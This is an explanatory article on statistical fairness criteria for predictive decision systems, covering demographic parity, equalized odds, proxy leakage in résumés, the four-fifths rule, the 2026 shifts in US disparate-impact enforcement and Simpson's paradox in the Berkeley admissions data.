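# Bias as statistical dependence on protected attributes: the main fairness criteria and why they conflict

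## Groups, predictions and what it means for them to be dependent

Banks, employers and courts use statistical predictions to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial. Such a system is biased in the statistical sense if a chosen quantity, such as its decisions, its errors or the outcomes of people with the same score, has different distributions in different groups. The groups differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age that is sensitive because of discrimination law or a history of mistreatment.

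The definition leaves open which quantity to compare, and the choice matters because the same system can look equal across groups on one quantity and unequal on another. This happened in the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The subject is older than machine learning. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) traces it to the psychometricians who, from the 1960s on, studied the fairness of educational tests by how well they predicted performance at school or work.

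### A hiring example

Suppose an employer screens job applicants with software. Five variables describe each applicant:

- A, the protected attribute: the applicant belongs to group a or group b.
- X, the features: everything the software receives about the applicant, such as years of experience, test results and the words of the résumé.
- Y, the outcome: Y = 1 if the applicant is qualified, Y = 0 if not.
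- R, the score: a number between 0 and 1 that the software computes from X, and that the employer reads as the probability that Y = 1.
- Ŷ (pronounced "Y-hat"), the decision: Ŷ = 1, meaning selected, if the score exceeds a threshold such as 0.5, and Ŷ = 0 otherwise.

Y is whatever the data record, which may differ from what the employer cares about. The example treats everyone's qualification as known, but a real employer learns Y only for the people it hires. "Positive" means "coded as 1". In hiring, the positive decision is the welcome one, but lenders commonly code a default as 1, so a false positive is a reliable borrower flagged as a risk. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the standard textbook on these criteria, call this reversal a frequent source of confusion.

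All the measures that follow are conditional probabilities. P(E | C), read "the probability of E given C", is the probability of E among cases where C holds, which equals P(E and C) divided by P(C). For example, the base rate of group a is P(Y = 1 | A = a), the share of the group that is qualified.

Each group has 1,000 applicants. In group a, 500 are qualified, and in group b, 200 are, so the base rates are 50% and 20%. In both groups, the software selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones. Sorting each group by outcome and decision gives four cells, which make up its confusion matrix.

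| Cell | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| True positives: qualified, selected | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives: qualified, rejected | 100 | 40 |
| False positives: unqualified, selected | 100 | 160 |
| True negatives: unqualified, rejected | 400 | 640 |

Every common measure divides some of these cells by a total. The measures differ mainly in which total goes underneath.

| Measure | Conditional probability | Group a | Group b |
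|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | P(Ŷ = 1 \| A) | 500/1,000 = 50% | 320/1,000 = 32% |
| True positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 1, A) | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 0, A) | 100/500 = 20% | 160/800 = 20% |
| Positive predictive value | P(Y = 1 \| Ŷ = 1, A) | 400/500 = 80% | 160/320 = 50% |
| Negative predictive value | P(Y = 0 \| Ŷ = 0, A) | 400/500 = 80% | 640/680 ≈ 94% |

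The same 2,000 decisions treat the two groups equally by one measure and unequally by three others. The software selects qualified people at the same rate in both groups, and unqualified people at the same rate in both groups. But it selects 500 people from group a and 320 from group b. Of those selected, four in five from group a are qualified, compared with one in two from group b. Of those rejected, 20% from group a are qualified, compared with about 6% from group b.

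Positive predictive value differs between the groups because their base rates differ. The software selects the same fraction of unqualified people in each group, but group b has 800 unqualified people and group a has 500. Group b also has fewer qualified people. As a result, the software selects 160 qualified and 160 unqualified people from group b.

### Dependence, and dependence given something else

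Two variables are independent if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. The decision is independent of the group, written Ŷ ⊥ A, if P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). In the example, the employer selects 50% of group a and 32% of group b, so the decision depends on the group. Knowing the decision also tells you something about the group, since 500 of the 820 people selected, or 61%, come from group a, though only half the applicants do. The requirement is stricter for a score, because R ⊥ A holds only if the whole distribution of scores is the same in both groups, so that selection rates match at every threshold the employer might pick.

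U and V are conditionally independent given W, written U ⊥ V | W, if for each value of W they are independent among the people with that value. In the example, the decision depends on the group overall, but both groups have a selection rate of 80% among the qualified and 20% among the unqualified. So Ŷ ⊥ A | Y holds although Ŷ ⊥ A does not.

Conversely, an employer that selected 200 people from each group, all of them qualified, would have equal selection rates but would have taken 40% of the qualified people in group a and all of those in group b. Neither kind of independence implies the other, so an audit has to specify which it tested. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes both problems. A ranking may correlate with gender only because gender correlates with a relevant feature such as education, or it may look fair on average yet consistently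 place members of one group lower than others with identical relevant features.

Researchers have proposed dozens of fairness criteria. Barocas and colleagues reduce them to essentially three, which differ in what one compares across groups and what one holds fixed while comparing:

- Independence, R ⊥ A: compare scores or decisions, holding nothing fixed.
- Separation, R ⊥ A | Y: compare scores or decisions among people with the same outcome.
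- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | R: compare outcomes among people with the same score.

With the decision Ŷ in place of the score R, the example satisfies separation but violates independence and sufficiency. Anyone can verify this from the table of counts, because each criterion depends only on the joint distribution of A, Y and R (or Ŷ), not on how the software reached its decisions or why it was built.

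### Bias, prejudice and biased estimators

Mitchell and colleagues call "biased" an overloaded word that, in the popular press, has come to mean that a model's performance "unjustifiably differs" across disadvantaged groups. The statistical definition leaves out "unjustifiably" and requires only a difference. One can measure whether two distributions differ, but a table of counts isn't enough to determine whether the difference is justified.

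The definition does not require a motive such as prejudice. The software in the example has no attitude towards group b, and a manager who despises group b might still select at equal rates for fear of a lawsuit. Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where they warn that biases can do harm "regardless of intent".

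Statisticians also use "bias" in an older sense, for the difference between an estimator's average value over repeated samples and the true quantity. NIST describes this kind of bias as a systematic distortion, in contrast to random error, which balances out on average. An estimator can be unbiased in this sense even when it measures bias in a system's decisions. Suppose an auditor draws 100 applicants at random from each group and subtracts one selection rate from the other. Any single result may be off, but the average over many samples is 18 percentage points, which is the true gap. The auditor therefore has an unbiased estimate of how far the system violates independence.

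Standards bodies now also use "bias" in the group-comparison sense. The assessment chapter of ISO/IEC's technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) starts with the confusion matrix and then covers equalized odds and demographic parity, the usual names for separation and independence when the output is a yes-or-no decision.

### Why deleting the protected attribute does not remove the dependence

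Fairness through unawareness means trying to prevent dependence on A by keeping A out of the system. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of an employer who omits gender and ethnicity from résumés, but judges the approach generally insufficient.

In the running example, unawareness would not change the selection rates. Suppose the software is a single test that qualified people pass 80% of the time and unqualified people pass 20% of the time, regardless of group. The test never receives A, but the selection rates are still 50% and 32% because qualification itself depends on the group. Unawareness guarantees R ⊥ A if the features X, taken together, are independent of A, since any function of X is then also independent of A. Real features rarely meet this condition.

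Sometimes a single feature can reveal group membership. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank whose system learns that people in a certain postal code tend to default. If most people who live there share a skin colour, the postal code brings that information into the decision. The same work quotes Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst on what researchers call "redundant encodings", where other data already encode membership in the protected class. A feature can do this even when its overall correlation with the group is weak. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), in which a researcher at the lender Upstart proposes a way to detect such proxies, considers a feature that is 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for some members. If 5% of group b and nobody in group a lists a certain club on their résumé, the correlation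 between club and group is only about 0.16, yet anyone who lists the club is certain to be in group b.

More often, many features each carry a little information about group membership. Barocas and colleagues give the example of visits to pinterest.com, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female, far too small to classify anyone. A browsing history contains many such correlations, and they add up. Suppose each feature follows a bell curve in both groups, with means 0.2 standard deviations apart, and the features are independent within each group. When n features are added together, the distance between the group means grows in proportion to n, but the spread of the sum grows only with √n, so the means are 0.2√n standard deviations apart. If the groups are equal in size, a cutoff halfway between the means classifies people correctly with probability Φ(0.1√n), where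 Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

| Number of features | People assigned to the right group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 400 | 98% |

Features that carry overlapping information about the group add less than this, but modern systems receive thousands of features. If the group helps to predict Y, combinations of features that predict the group help too, and training will tend to find them even if the algorithm was not designed to reconstruct the group. Amazon's résumé-screening tool, which drew criticism in 2018, is a well-known example. It did not receive applicants' gender, but it had learned from past hiring to favour words that men used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

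In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) trained classifiers to predict gender from the text of real résumés. They matched 174,000 men who had applied to eight US technology firms with 174,000 women applicants who had the same type of degree and field, similar experience and similar skills. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen man and a randomly chosen woman in the right order (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A simple word-count model reached 0.85. It reached 0.78 after they removed names and contact details, and 0.75 after they also removed gendered words and hobbies. A stronger language model reached 0.82 on the same stripped text.

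The accumulation is easier to see in an artificial setting. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote nameless résumés for Singaporean jobs and added personal details one category at a time. They scored a language model's guesses at gender by F1, which combines positive predictive value and true positive rate into one number between 0 and 1. The F1 was 0.47 when languages were the only personal details, and rose to 0.77 when school and professional activities were added, then to 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. They deliberately chose stereotyped details (baking for women, building PCs for men), so the figures show how details can combine to reveal gender but are weak evidence of how much an ordinary résumé reveals.

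Sometimes a few features are enough to recover a protected attribute. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from identical profiles, changing only the applicant's name. They then deleted the names and neutralized gendered word forms. A simple classifier still recovered the gender of the deleted name from a handful of words, with an AUC of 0.90 for ChatGPT's résumés, 0.92 for Gemini's and 0.75 for those of a mid-sized Qwen model. The models tended to describe women as *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, and men with some near-synonym. Whether the name was German or Turkish was almost impossible to recover, so leakage needs to be measured separately for each attribute.

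Leininger and colleagues stress that even if a classifier can recover the group, this does not prove that a hiring system uses it. To test for use, Tan and colleagues asked 18 language models to choose between each résumé with personal details typical of a group and an otherwise identical one without them. Win rates for the best- and worst-treated groups differed by 6.5 percentage points on average, and résumés with details typical of Chinese men most often ranked first. Some of those details, such as a robotics club, might signal a real skill. But when résumés differed only in the stated language and the jobs required no particular language, the Chinese-associated version still won most often in all four models tested.

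Deleting every feature in X that reveals the group would often remove useful information too, because the features that reveal the group are often the ones that help prediction. Parasurama and Sedoc could remove gender-predictive words until a gender classifier's AUC fell to about 0.7 without hurting a model that predicted callbacks, but removing more made that model perform worse. The 0.7 probably overstates how much gender information they removed, since they did not retrain the classifier on the stripped text, and a retrained one might have found other clues. Deletion can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Barocas and colleagues give the example of medication, where the right treatment sometimes depends on race because race correlates with an underlying cause, so forcing prescriptions to be uncorrelated with race could harm the patient.

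## Equal selection rates, overall and among comparable people

A system's output can depend on a protected attribute even when the attribute is not an input, so an auditor has to examine the output. The simplest check compares how often each group receives the positive decision, which requires no information about outcomes. US regulators have used this check since the 1970s.

### What the criterion requires

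For a score, the independence criterion requires equal selection rates at every threshold t, so that P(R > t | A = a) = P(R > t | A = b). For a decision, it requires only that the two groups' selection rates match, which most authors call demographic parity or statistical parity. Each group then makes up the same share of the people selected as of the people who applied. Because the definition does not include the outcome Y, an auditor can check the criterion on the day of the decisions, without waiting to learn who repaid the loan or did the job well.

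If the scores satisfy independence and the employer applies one threshold t to everybody, the decisions satisfy it too, because each group's selection rate is P(R > t | A), which is the same for every group. Using different thresholds for different groups can break independence. Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. A common threshold of 0.5 selects half of each group, but thresholds of 0.5 for group a and 0.7 for group b select 50% and 30%.

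Setting a different threshold for each group can also repair a violation. If group a's scores range evenly from 0.2 to 1 and group b's from 0 to 0.8, a common threshold of 0.5 selects 62.5% of group a and 37.5% of group b, while thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 select half of each. The decisions then satisfy the criterion even though the scores do not. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer who wants more equal selection rates has to change the test or how much weight it carries.

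### Measuring the gap

In the running example, the selection rates of 50% and 32% differ by 18 percentage points, and the ratio of the lower to the higher is 0.64. Under parity, the difference would be 0 and the ratio 1. Of two employers, one can be further from parity when measured by the difference and the other when measured by the ratio.

| Selection rates (a, b) | Difference | Ratio | Rejection rate of b divided by that of a |
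|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 32% | 18 points | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| 5%, 3.2% | 1.8 points | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| 98%, 80% | 18 points | 0.82 | 10 |

The employer in the second row hires few people from either group, so the difference looks negligible, but members of group a are still more than one and a half times as likely to get the job. The employer in the third row has the same difference as the first and a ratio much closer to 1, but rejects members of group b ten times as often as members of group a. The ratio therefore depends heavily on whether it compares selections or rejections, while the size of the difference is the same for both.

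### The four-fifths rule and New York's impact ratio

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against discrimination at work, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines' four-fifths rule, the agencies compare the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate, and generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact". The software in the example has a ratio of 0.64, and would have to select 400 people from group b instead of 320 to reach 0.8.

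The 0.8 threshold is a rule of thumb. Under the Guidelines, the agencies may find adverse impact in a smaller gap if it is both statistically and practically significant, and may disregard a larger gap based on small numbers.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, uses the same ratio without the cutoff. An employer that screens candidates with an automated tool must have had an independent auditor examine it within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each category's selection rate by that of the category with the highest rate, and reports this "impact ratio" by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Because there is no cutoff, an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.64 has still met the audit requirement, but using a tool that was never audited breaks the law even if its ratio would be 0.95.

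Many tools only produce a score, and the employer makes the selection. The auditor of such a tool calculates the share of people in each category who score above the median of the whole sample. This tests independence at a single threshold, which is rarely the relevant one because few employers hire half of their applicants. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with the same centre in both groups, but group b's curve is only 0.7 times as wide. Half of each group scores above the median, so the published ratio is 1. But at a cutoff that 5% of group a passes, only about 0.9% of group b passes, and the ratio is 0.19.

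In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, nearly all with ratios above 0.8. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool, so a missing report does not prove a violation. This discretion also makes the published ratios a poor guide to hiring software in general, because an employer with a bad result has an incentive to decide that the law does not apply.

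### Why a disparity is not yet discrimination in law

The legal theory behind these ratios is disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful because of its effects. The Supreme Court adopted it in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991.

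A claim under Title VII goes through three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) lays out:

1. The person complaining shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person complaining can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

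A ratio of 0.64 is evidence only for the first step, and it may not be enough even for that. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the others. The Supreme Court wanted them to identify the specific hiring practice that produced the imbalance. It reasoned that if raw workforce statistics were enough, many employers would see racial quotas as their only practical option.

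*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows the risk of treating unequal selection rates as proof of discrimination. The city of New Haven gave its firefighters promotion exams, and 64% of white candidates passed the captain's exam compared with 37.5% of Black candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court agreed that the pass rates were well below the four-fifths standard but held that the city had itself discriminated by race. The disparity alone did not give the city enough reason to expect to lose such a suit, and it had no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that an equally good alternative existed.

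European law makes a similar distinction. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) explains that a statistical disparity may be enough for a court to presume discrimination. The employer or lender must then prove that it treated people equally. The definition includes disadvantages that a practice would cause, so an auditor can look for them before anyone uses the system.

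### US enforcement in late 2026

The US government has turned against the theory of disparate impact. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 directed the EEOC and other agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact cases, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The Justice Department's press release on the later legal opinion quotes the order's objection that the theory creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination wherever outcomes differ between groups.

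In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department followed in July 2026. In August the Federal Trade Commission renounced disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

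For hiring, the main step was an opinion of 9 June 2026 from the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. The office concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional as they stand, because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent and so push employers towards decisions based on race. It interprets disparate impact under Title VII as only a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Under this reading, aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary.

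The employer in the example would still have a ratio of 0.64, but under the opinion it would need only to show that the software is helpful for a valid business purpose. Under the Guidelines, it would have to validate the software, for instance by showing that the software's results correlate with job performance. That kind of study requires 34 "essential" items of documentation, according to the opinion.

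The opinion's strongest point is that almost every hiring practice has some disparate impact on some group, so nearly every employer faces a heavy burden of justification. But the Guidelines define adverse impact as discrimination "unless the procedure has been validated", so a practice's ratio alone is not enough to condemn it. The dispute is about how much evidence an employer should have to produce. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the stricter approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. Burrows argues that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that this test matters more when even the employer cannot explain why software rejected someone.

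The four-fifths rule was still in effect in early December 2026. The June opinion described the Guidelines as "still in effect today", and in July the EEOC announced plans to rescind them. Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026), a law firm update, lists separate actions against the interpretive rules and against the duty to keep records of how selection procedures affect each group. A summary in the National Law Review notes that these plans do not change existing law. By autumn the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but no final rule had appeared by early December.

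Rescinding the Guidelines would leave much of the law on disparate impact in place. The Guidelines appear in four parts of the federal regulations, only one of which belongs to the EEOC, according to a notice from the agency (2025). They were never binding in the way a statute is, because Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only about procedure, recordkeeping and reporting, as the agency states in its 2026 regulatory plan. Disparate impact remains in the statute, and Seyfarth notes that an agency cannot repeal it. Workers can still sue under Title VII and state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Local Law 144 has its own definition of the impact ratio and does not depend on the federal rule.

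The June opinion also does not cover age claims, which rest on a different statute. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in May 2025 that applicants aged 40 and over could join a collective action alleging that Workday's hiring software disproportionately screens them out. The court did not decide in that ruling whether the software discriminates.

### The perfect predictor and the careless employer

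Defining fairness as equal selection rates has two well-known defects. First, a system that makes no mistakes can violate the definition. A perfect predictor in the running example would select exactly the qualified people, 500 from group a and 200 from group b. Its selection rates would be 50% and 20%, a ratio of 0.40, further from parity than the flawed software's 0.64. To select 700 people at equal rates, the employer would have to take 350 from each group, rejecting 150 qualified people from group a and accepting 150 unqualified people from group b.

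Grazioso and colleagues observe that if an illness is more common in one sex, clinicians have no reason to want a test to predict it equally often in men and women. Equal prediction rates would mean missed diagnoses in one group or false alarms in the other.

The other defect is that a system can satisfy the criterion and still treat one group badly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2012) describes an employer who deliberately selects unqualified members of a group to build a bad track record for it. Suppose, unlike in the running example, that half of the 1,000 applicants in each group are qualified, and that a firm hires 400 people from each. It reads the applications from group a carefully and picks 400 qualified people, but it picks 400 people from group b at random, of whom about 200 are qualified. The selection rates are equal, but a year later the firm's records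 show that everyone it hired from group a could do the job, compared with about half of those from group b. The firm can then cite the records as a reason to hire fewer people from group b.

This can happen without malice, because a firm that has always recruited from one group may know which schools and past jobs predict success in that group but not in the other. A firm that wants to satisfy an auditor with little effort can also make up the shortfall with whoever is available. Barocas and colleagues warn that meeting any one of the three main criteria "permits blatantly unfair solutions". This criterion does so because it requires equal selection rates without constraining which people the firm selects from each group.

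Defenders of equal selection rates can largely concede the point about carelessness by treating equal rates as one requirement among several and checking separately whether the people selected from each group are equally well chosen. The perfect predictor is a harder problem, because an accurate system can still violate equal selection rates when other requirements are added. Defenders have two replies, both based on the view that accuracy about Y does not settle what people are owed.

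The first reply is that people can have equal claims to a good whatever Y turns out to be. Suppose a city has too few places on a training course for unemployed residents, and gives them to the people whom a model expects to find work afterwards. Even if the model is right about everyone, its accuracy does not justify giving one group half as many places per head if residents have an equal claim to public training. The reply is weaker for a surgeon's post, because the selection is meant to find people who can operate.

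The second reply is that the recorded outcome may be wrong. Suppose that 500 people in group b are qualified, as many as in group a, but the managers who wrote the records marked 300 of them as unqualified. The recorded base rate is then 20%, and a system that predicts the records perfectly repeats all 300 errors while appearing to make none. The independence criterion does not use Y, so checking it reveals a gap in selection rates that a comparison with the records would miss. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, call the assumption behind this reply "we're all equal", meaning that the groups do not differ in the relevant trait and that any difference in the data comes from how people measured it.

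That assumption needs separate evidence, because distrust of the records shows only that the base rates might be equal. Even if they are equal, knowing that the employer should select 500 people from group b does not reveal which 300 people the managers misjudged. An employer who fills the places at random makes the careless selection that Dwork and colleagues described.

### Comparable people, and the Berkeley admissions

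A natural compromise is to demand equal rates only among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Choose a factor W, such as the job a person applied for or their years of experience. Conditional statistical parity, a name used by Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, holds if Ŷ ⊥ A | W. In other words, for every value w that occurs in both groups,

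P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A = b).

The best-known example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) examines all 12,763 applications. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. The women's admission rate was 0.78 times the men's, just under four-fifths, and with so many applicants chance could not explain the difference.

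Each department made its own decisions, so they looked for the departments responsible. Of the 85 departments where a comparison was possible, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six admitted significantly fewer men. When they combined the departments, accounting for where people had applied, they found a small but statistically significant advantage for women.

The figures for the six largest departments, which later became a standard textbook example, make the reversal easy to follow.

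| Department | Men who applied | Men admitted | Women who applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, and trailed by only three or four points in the other two. In the six departments together they trailed by 14 points. The explanation is that a group's overall rate is an average of its rates in each department, weighted by where its members applied:

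P(Ŷ = 1 | A) = Σ P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A) × P(W = w | A), summed over all departments w.

More than half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted nearly two thirds of their applicants. Most of the women applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. If each department had admitted men and women at the same rate, equal to its actual rate for all applicants, the six departments together would still have admitted 45% of the men and 30% of the women. The difference in where men and women applied is therefore enough to produce the whole gap.

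We can also adjust the overall rates for differences in where men and women applied. If each sex had applied to the six departments in the same proportions as the whole applicant pool, and each department had kept its actual rates for men and women, the overall rates would have been 39% for men and 43% for women. Statisticians call this kind of reversal between the total and its parts Simpson's paradox.

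### What the choice of W can reveal, explain or hide

The department figures and the total are both correct. The department figures are evidence about how admissions committees treated their applicants, while the total reflects everything that determined how many women went on to graduate study at Berkeley, including which fields they applied to and how many places those fields had.

Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell still saw a problem. The departments that were easier to enter tended to require more mathematics, and in their view earlier schooling and socialization had steered women away from these and towards crowded, poorly funded fields with worse job prospects. Comparing men and women within each department largely clears the admissions committees of bias, but not the schools or a university that decides how many places to fund in each field.

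Conditioning can also reveal a disparity when overall selection rates are equal. Suppose a firm receives 1,000 applications from each group and selects 400 people from each, but 200 applicants in group a and 600 in group b have a degree.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Selected among those with a degree | 160 of 200 (80%) | 360 of 600 (60%) |
| Selected among those without | 240 of 800 (30%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
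| Selected overall | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |

The firm passes the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 1. Yet at each level of education, the selection rate for group b is 20 percentage points lower than for group a. If a degree is a fair measure of suitability for the job, members of group b have to be better qualified to be selected at the same rate.

In other cases, conditioning on W hides discrimination because W is itself a product of unequal treatment. Suppose a firm promotes men faster than equally good women, then awards bonuses purely by grade. Men and women within each grade receive bonuses at the same rate, so the bonuses satisfy conditional parity given grade, even though they carry over the bias in the promotions. Grazioso and colleagues warn more generally that conditioning on a stand-in for the protected characteristic may mask a disparity. For example, a bank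 that refuses every applicant from one postal code satisfies conditional parity given postal code, even if nearly everyone who lives there belongs to one group.

Conditional parity becomes empty if W is the full set of features X. Any system that computes its decision from X alone, by a fixed rule, gives the same decision to everyone with the same X, so it satisfies Ŷ ⊥ A | X whatever the rule is. Every system that follows fairness through unawareness would pass. If W is instead a constant, everyone counts as comparable and the criterion is ordinary demographic parity. What conditional parity requires therefore depends almost entirely on which differences between people one accepts as good reasons for treating them differently.

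Adding factors one at a time does not lead steadily towards the truth either. The statistician William Kruskal raised this problem with Bickel about the Berkeley data. A department could admit every man from within the state and every woman from outside it, and reject everyone else. If half of the applicants of each sex come from within the state, the department admits 50% of men and 50% of women, and looks even-handed unless the applicants are also sorted by residence. Deciding which factors belong in W requires a view about what caused the differences, and the causes cannot be determined from the table of admissions alone.

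### Conditional demographic disparity in European law

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose a version of this comparison, conditional demographic disparity, as a standard measure for European courts. They found that the EU's Court of Justice has no fixed threshold like four-fifths and decides case by case what counts as a particular disadvantage, and for whom. They therefore argue against building one legal test into software, and say developers can usefully supply a standard set of statistics, based on this measure, for judges to interpret.

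A group suffers demographic disparity if it forms a larger share of the people refused than of the people accepted. In the six Berkeley departments combined, women were 46% of those rejected and 32% of those admitted, a disparity of 14 percentage points. The conditional version repeats the calculation within each level of W. Amazon later built the measure into its machine-learning software as an average over the levels, weighted by the number of people in each. For the six departments, this average is about −2 percentage points, a slight disparity against men.

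In legal terms, choosing W comes close to deciding what justifies a disadvantage, and Grazioso and colleagues compare the two directly. Anyone who treats credit history as a legitimate basis for comparison accepts, at least provisionally, that a bank may refuse people because of it. Publishing the disparity both with and without W lets a court see how much of the gap depends on that choice. The court would also need the figures for each level of W, because an average can cancel disparities that run in opposite directions. At Berkeley, the −2 points combine a disparity of 9 points against men in department A with one of 4 points against women in department E, and the advantage women had in department A does not help a woman rejected by department E.

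## Equal error rates across groups

Setting W to the outcome Y in conditional statistical parity gives the separation criterion, R ⊥ A | Y, which compares people with the same outcome. According to Barocas and colleagues, this is appealing because the outcome sorts people into "strata of equal claim to acceptance". A group with more qualified members can then receive more jobs without violating the criterion.

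### The criterion and its weaker forms

For a yes-or-no decision, separation requires two equalities:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b), equal true positive rates, and

Groups a and b have equal false positive rates when P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b).

Hardt, Price and Srebro call this equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It avoids both defects of equal selection rates. A perfect predictor always satisfies it, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in every group. The careless employer, which picked people at random in group b, fails it. Its true positive rate is 80% in group a and 40% in group b, and its false positive rate is 0% in group a and 40% in group b. To check equalized odds, however, an auditor needs to know Y, even for the people the system turned away.

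For a score, separation requires that among people with the same outcome, the distribution of scores is the same in every group. Applying any single threshold to everyone then gives equalized odds. Several weaker criteria require only part of this (E[R | …] is the average score of the people described after the bar).

| Criterion | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 1, A) |
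| Predictive equality | False positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 0, A) |
| Balance for the positive class | Average score of people with Y = 1, E[R \| Y = 1, A] |
| Balance for the negative class | Average score of people with Y = 0, E[R \| Y = 0, A] |

Hardt and colleagues introduced equal opportunity for cases where Y = 1 is the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) use the term "predictive equality" in their study of pretrial detention. The two balance conditions come from Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan's work on risk scores.

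Balance is weaker than separation because two groups can have the same average score but different distributions of scores. Suppose every qualified person in group a scores 0.6, while half of those in group b score 0.3 and half score 0.9. Both averages are 0.6, but a threshold of 0.5 selects all of the qualified people in group a and only half of those in group b. If the score is a decision coded 0 or 1, its average is the share of people selected, so the two balance conditions become equal opportunity and predictive equality.

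### What a false positive does to people

Which of the weaker forms matters most depends on what the label 1 stands for.

| | Hiring: 1 = qualified, selected | Pretrial detention: 1 = would commit a violent crime, detained |
|---|---|---|
| False positive | An unqualified person gets a job | A person who would have committed no violent crime goes to jail |
| False negative | A qualified person is turned away | A person who goes on to commit a violent crime goes free |

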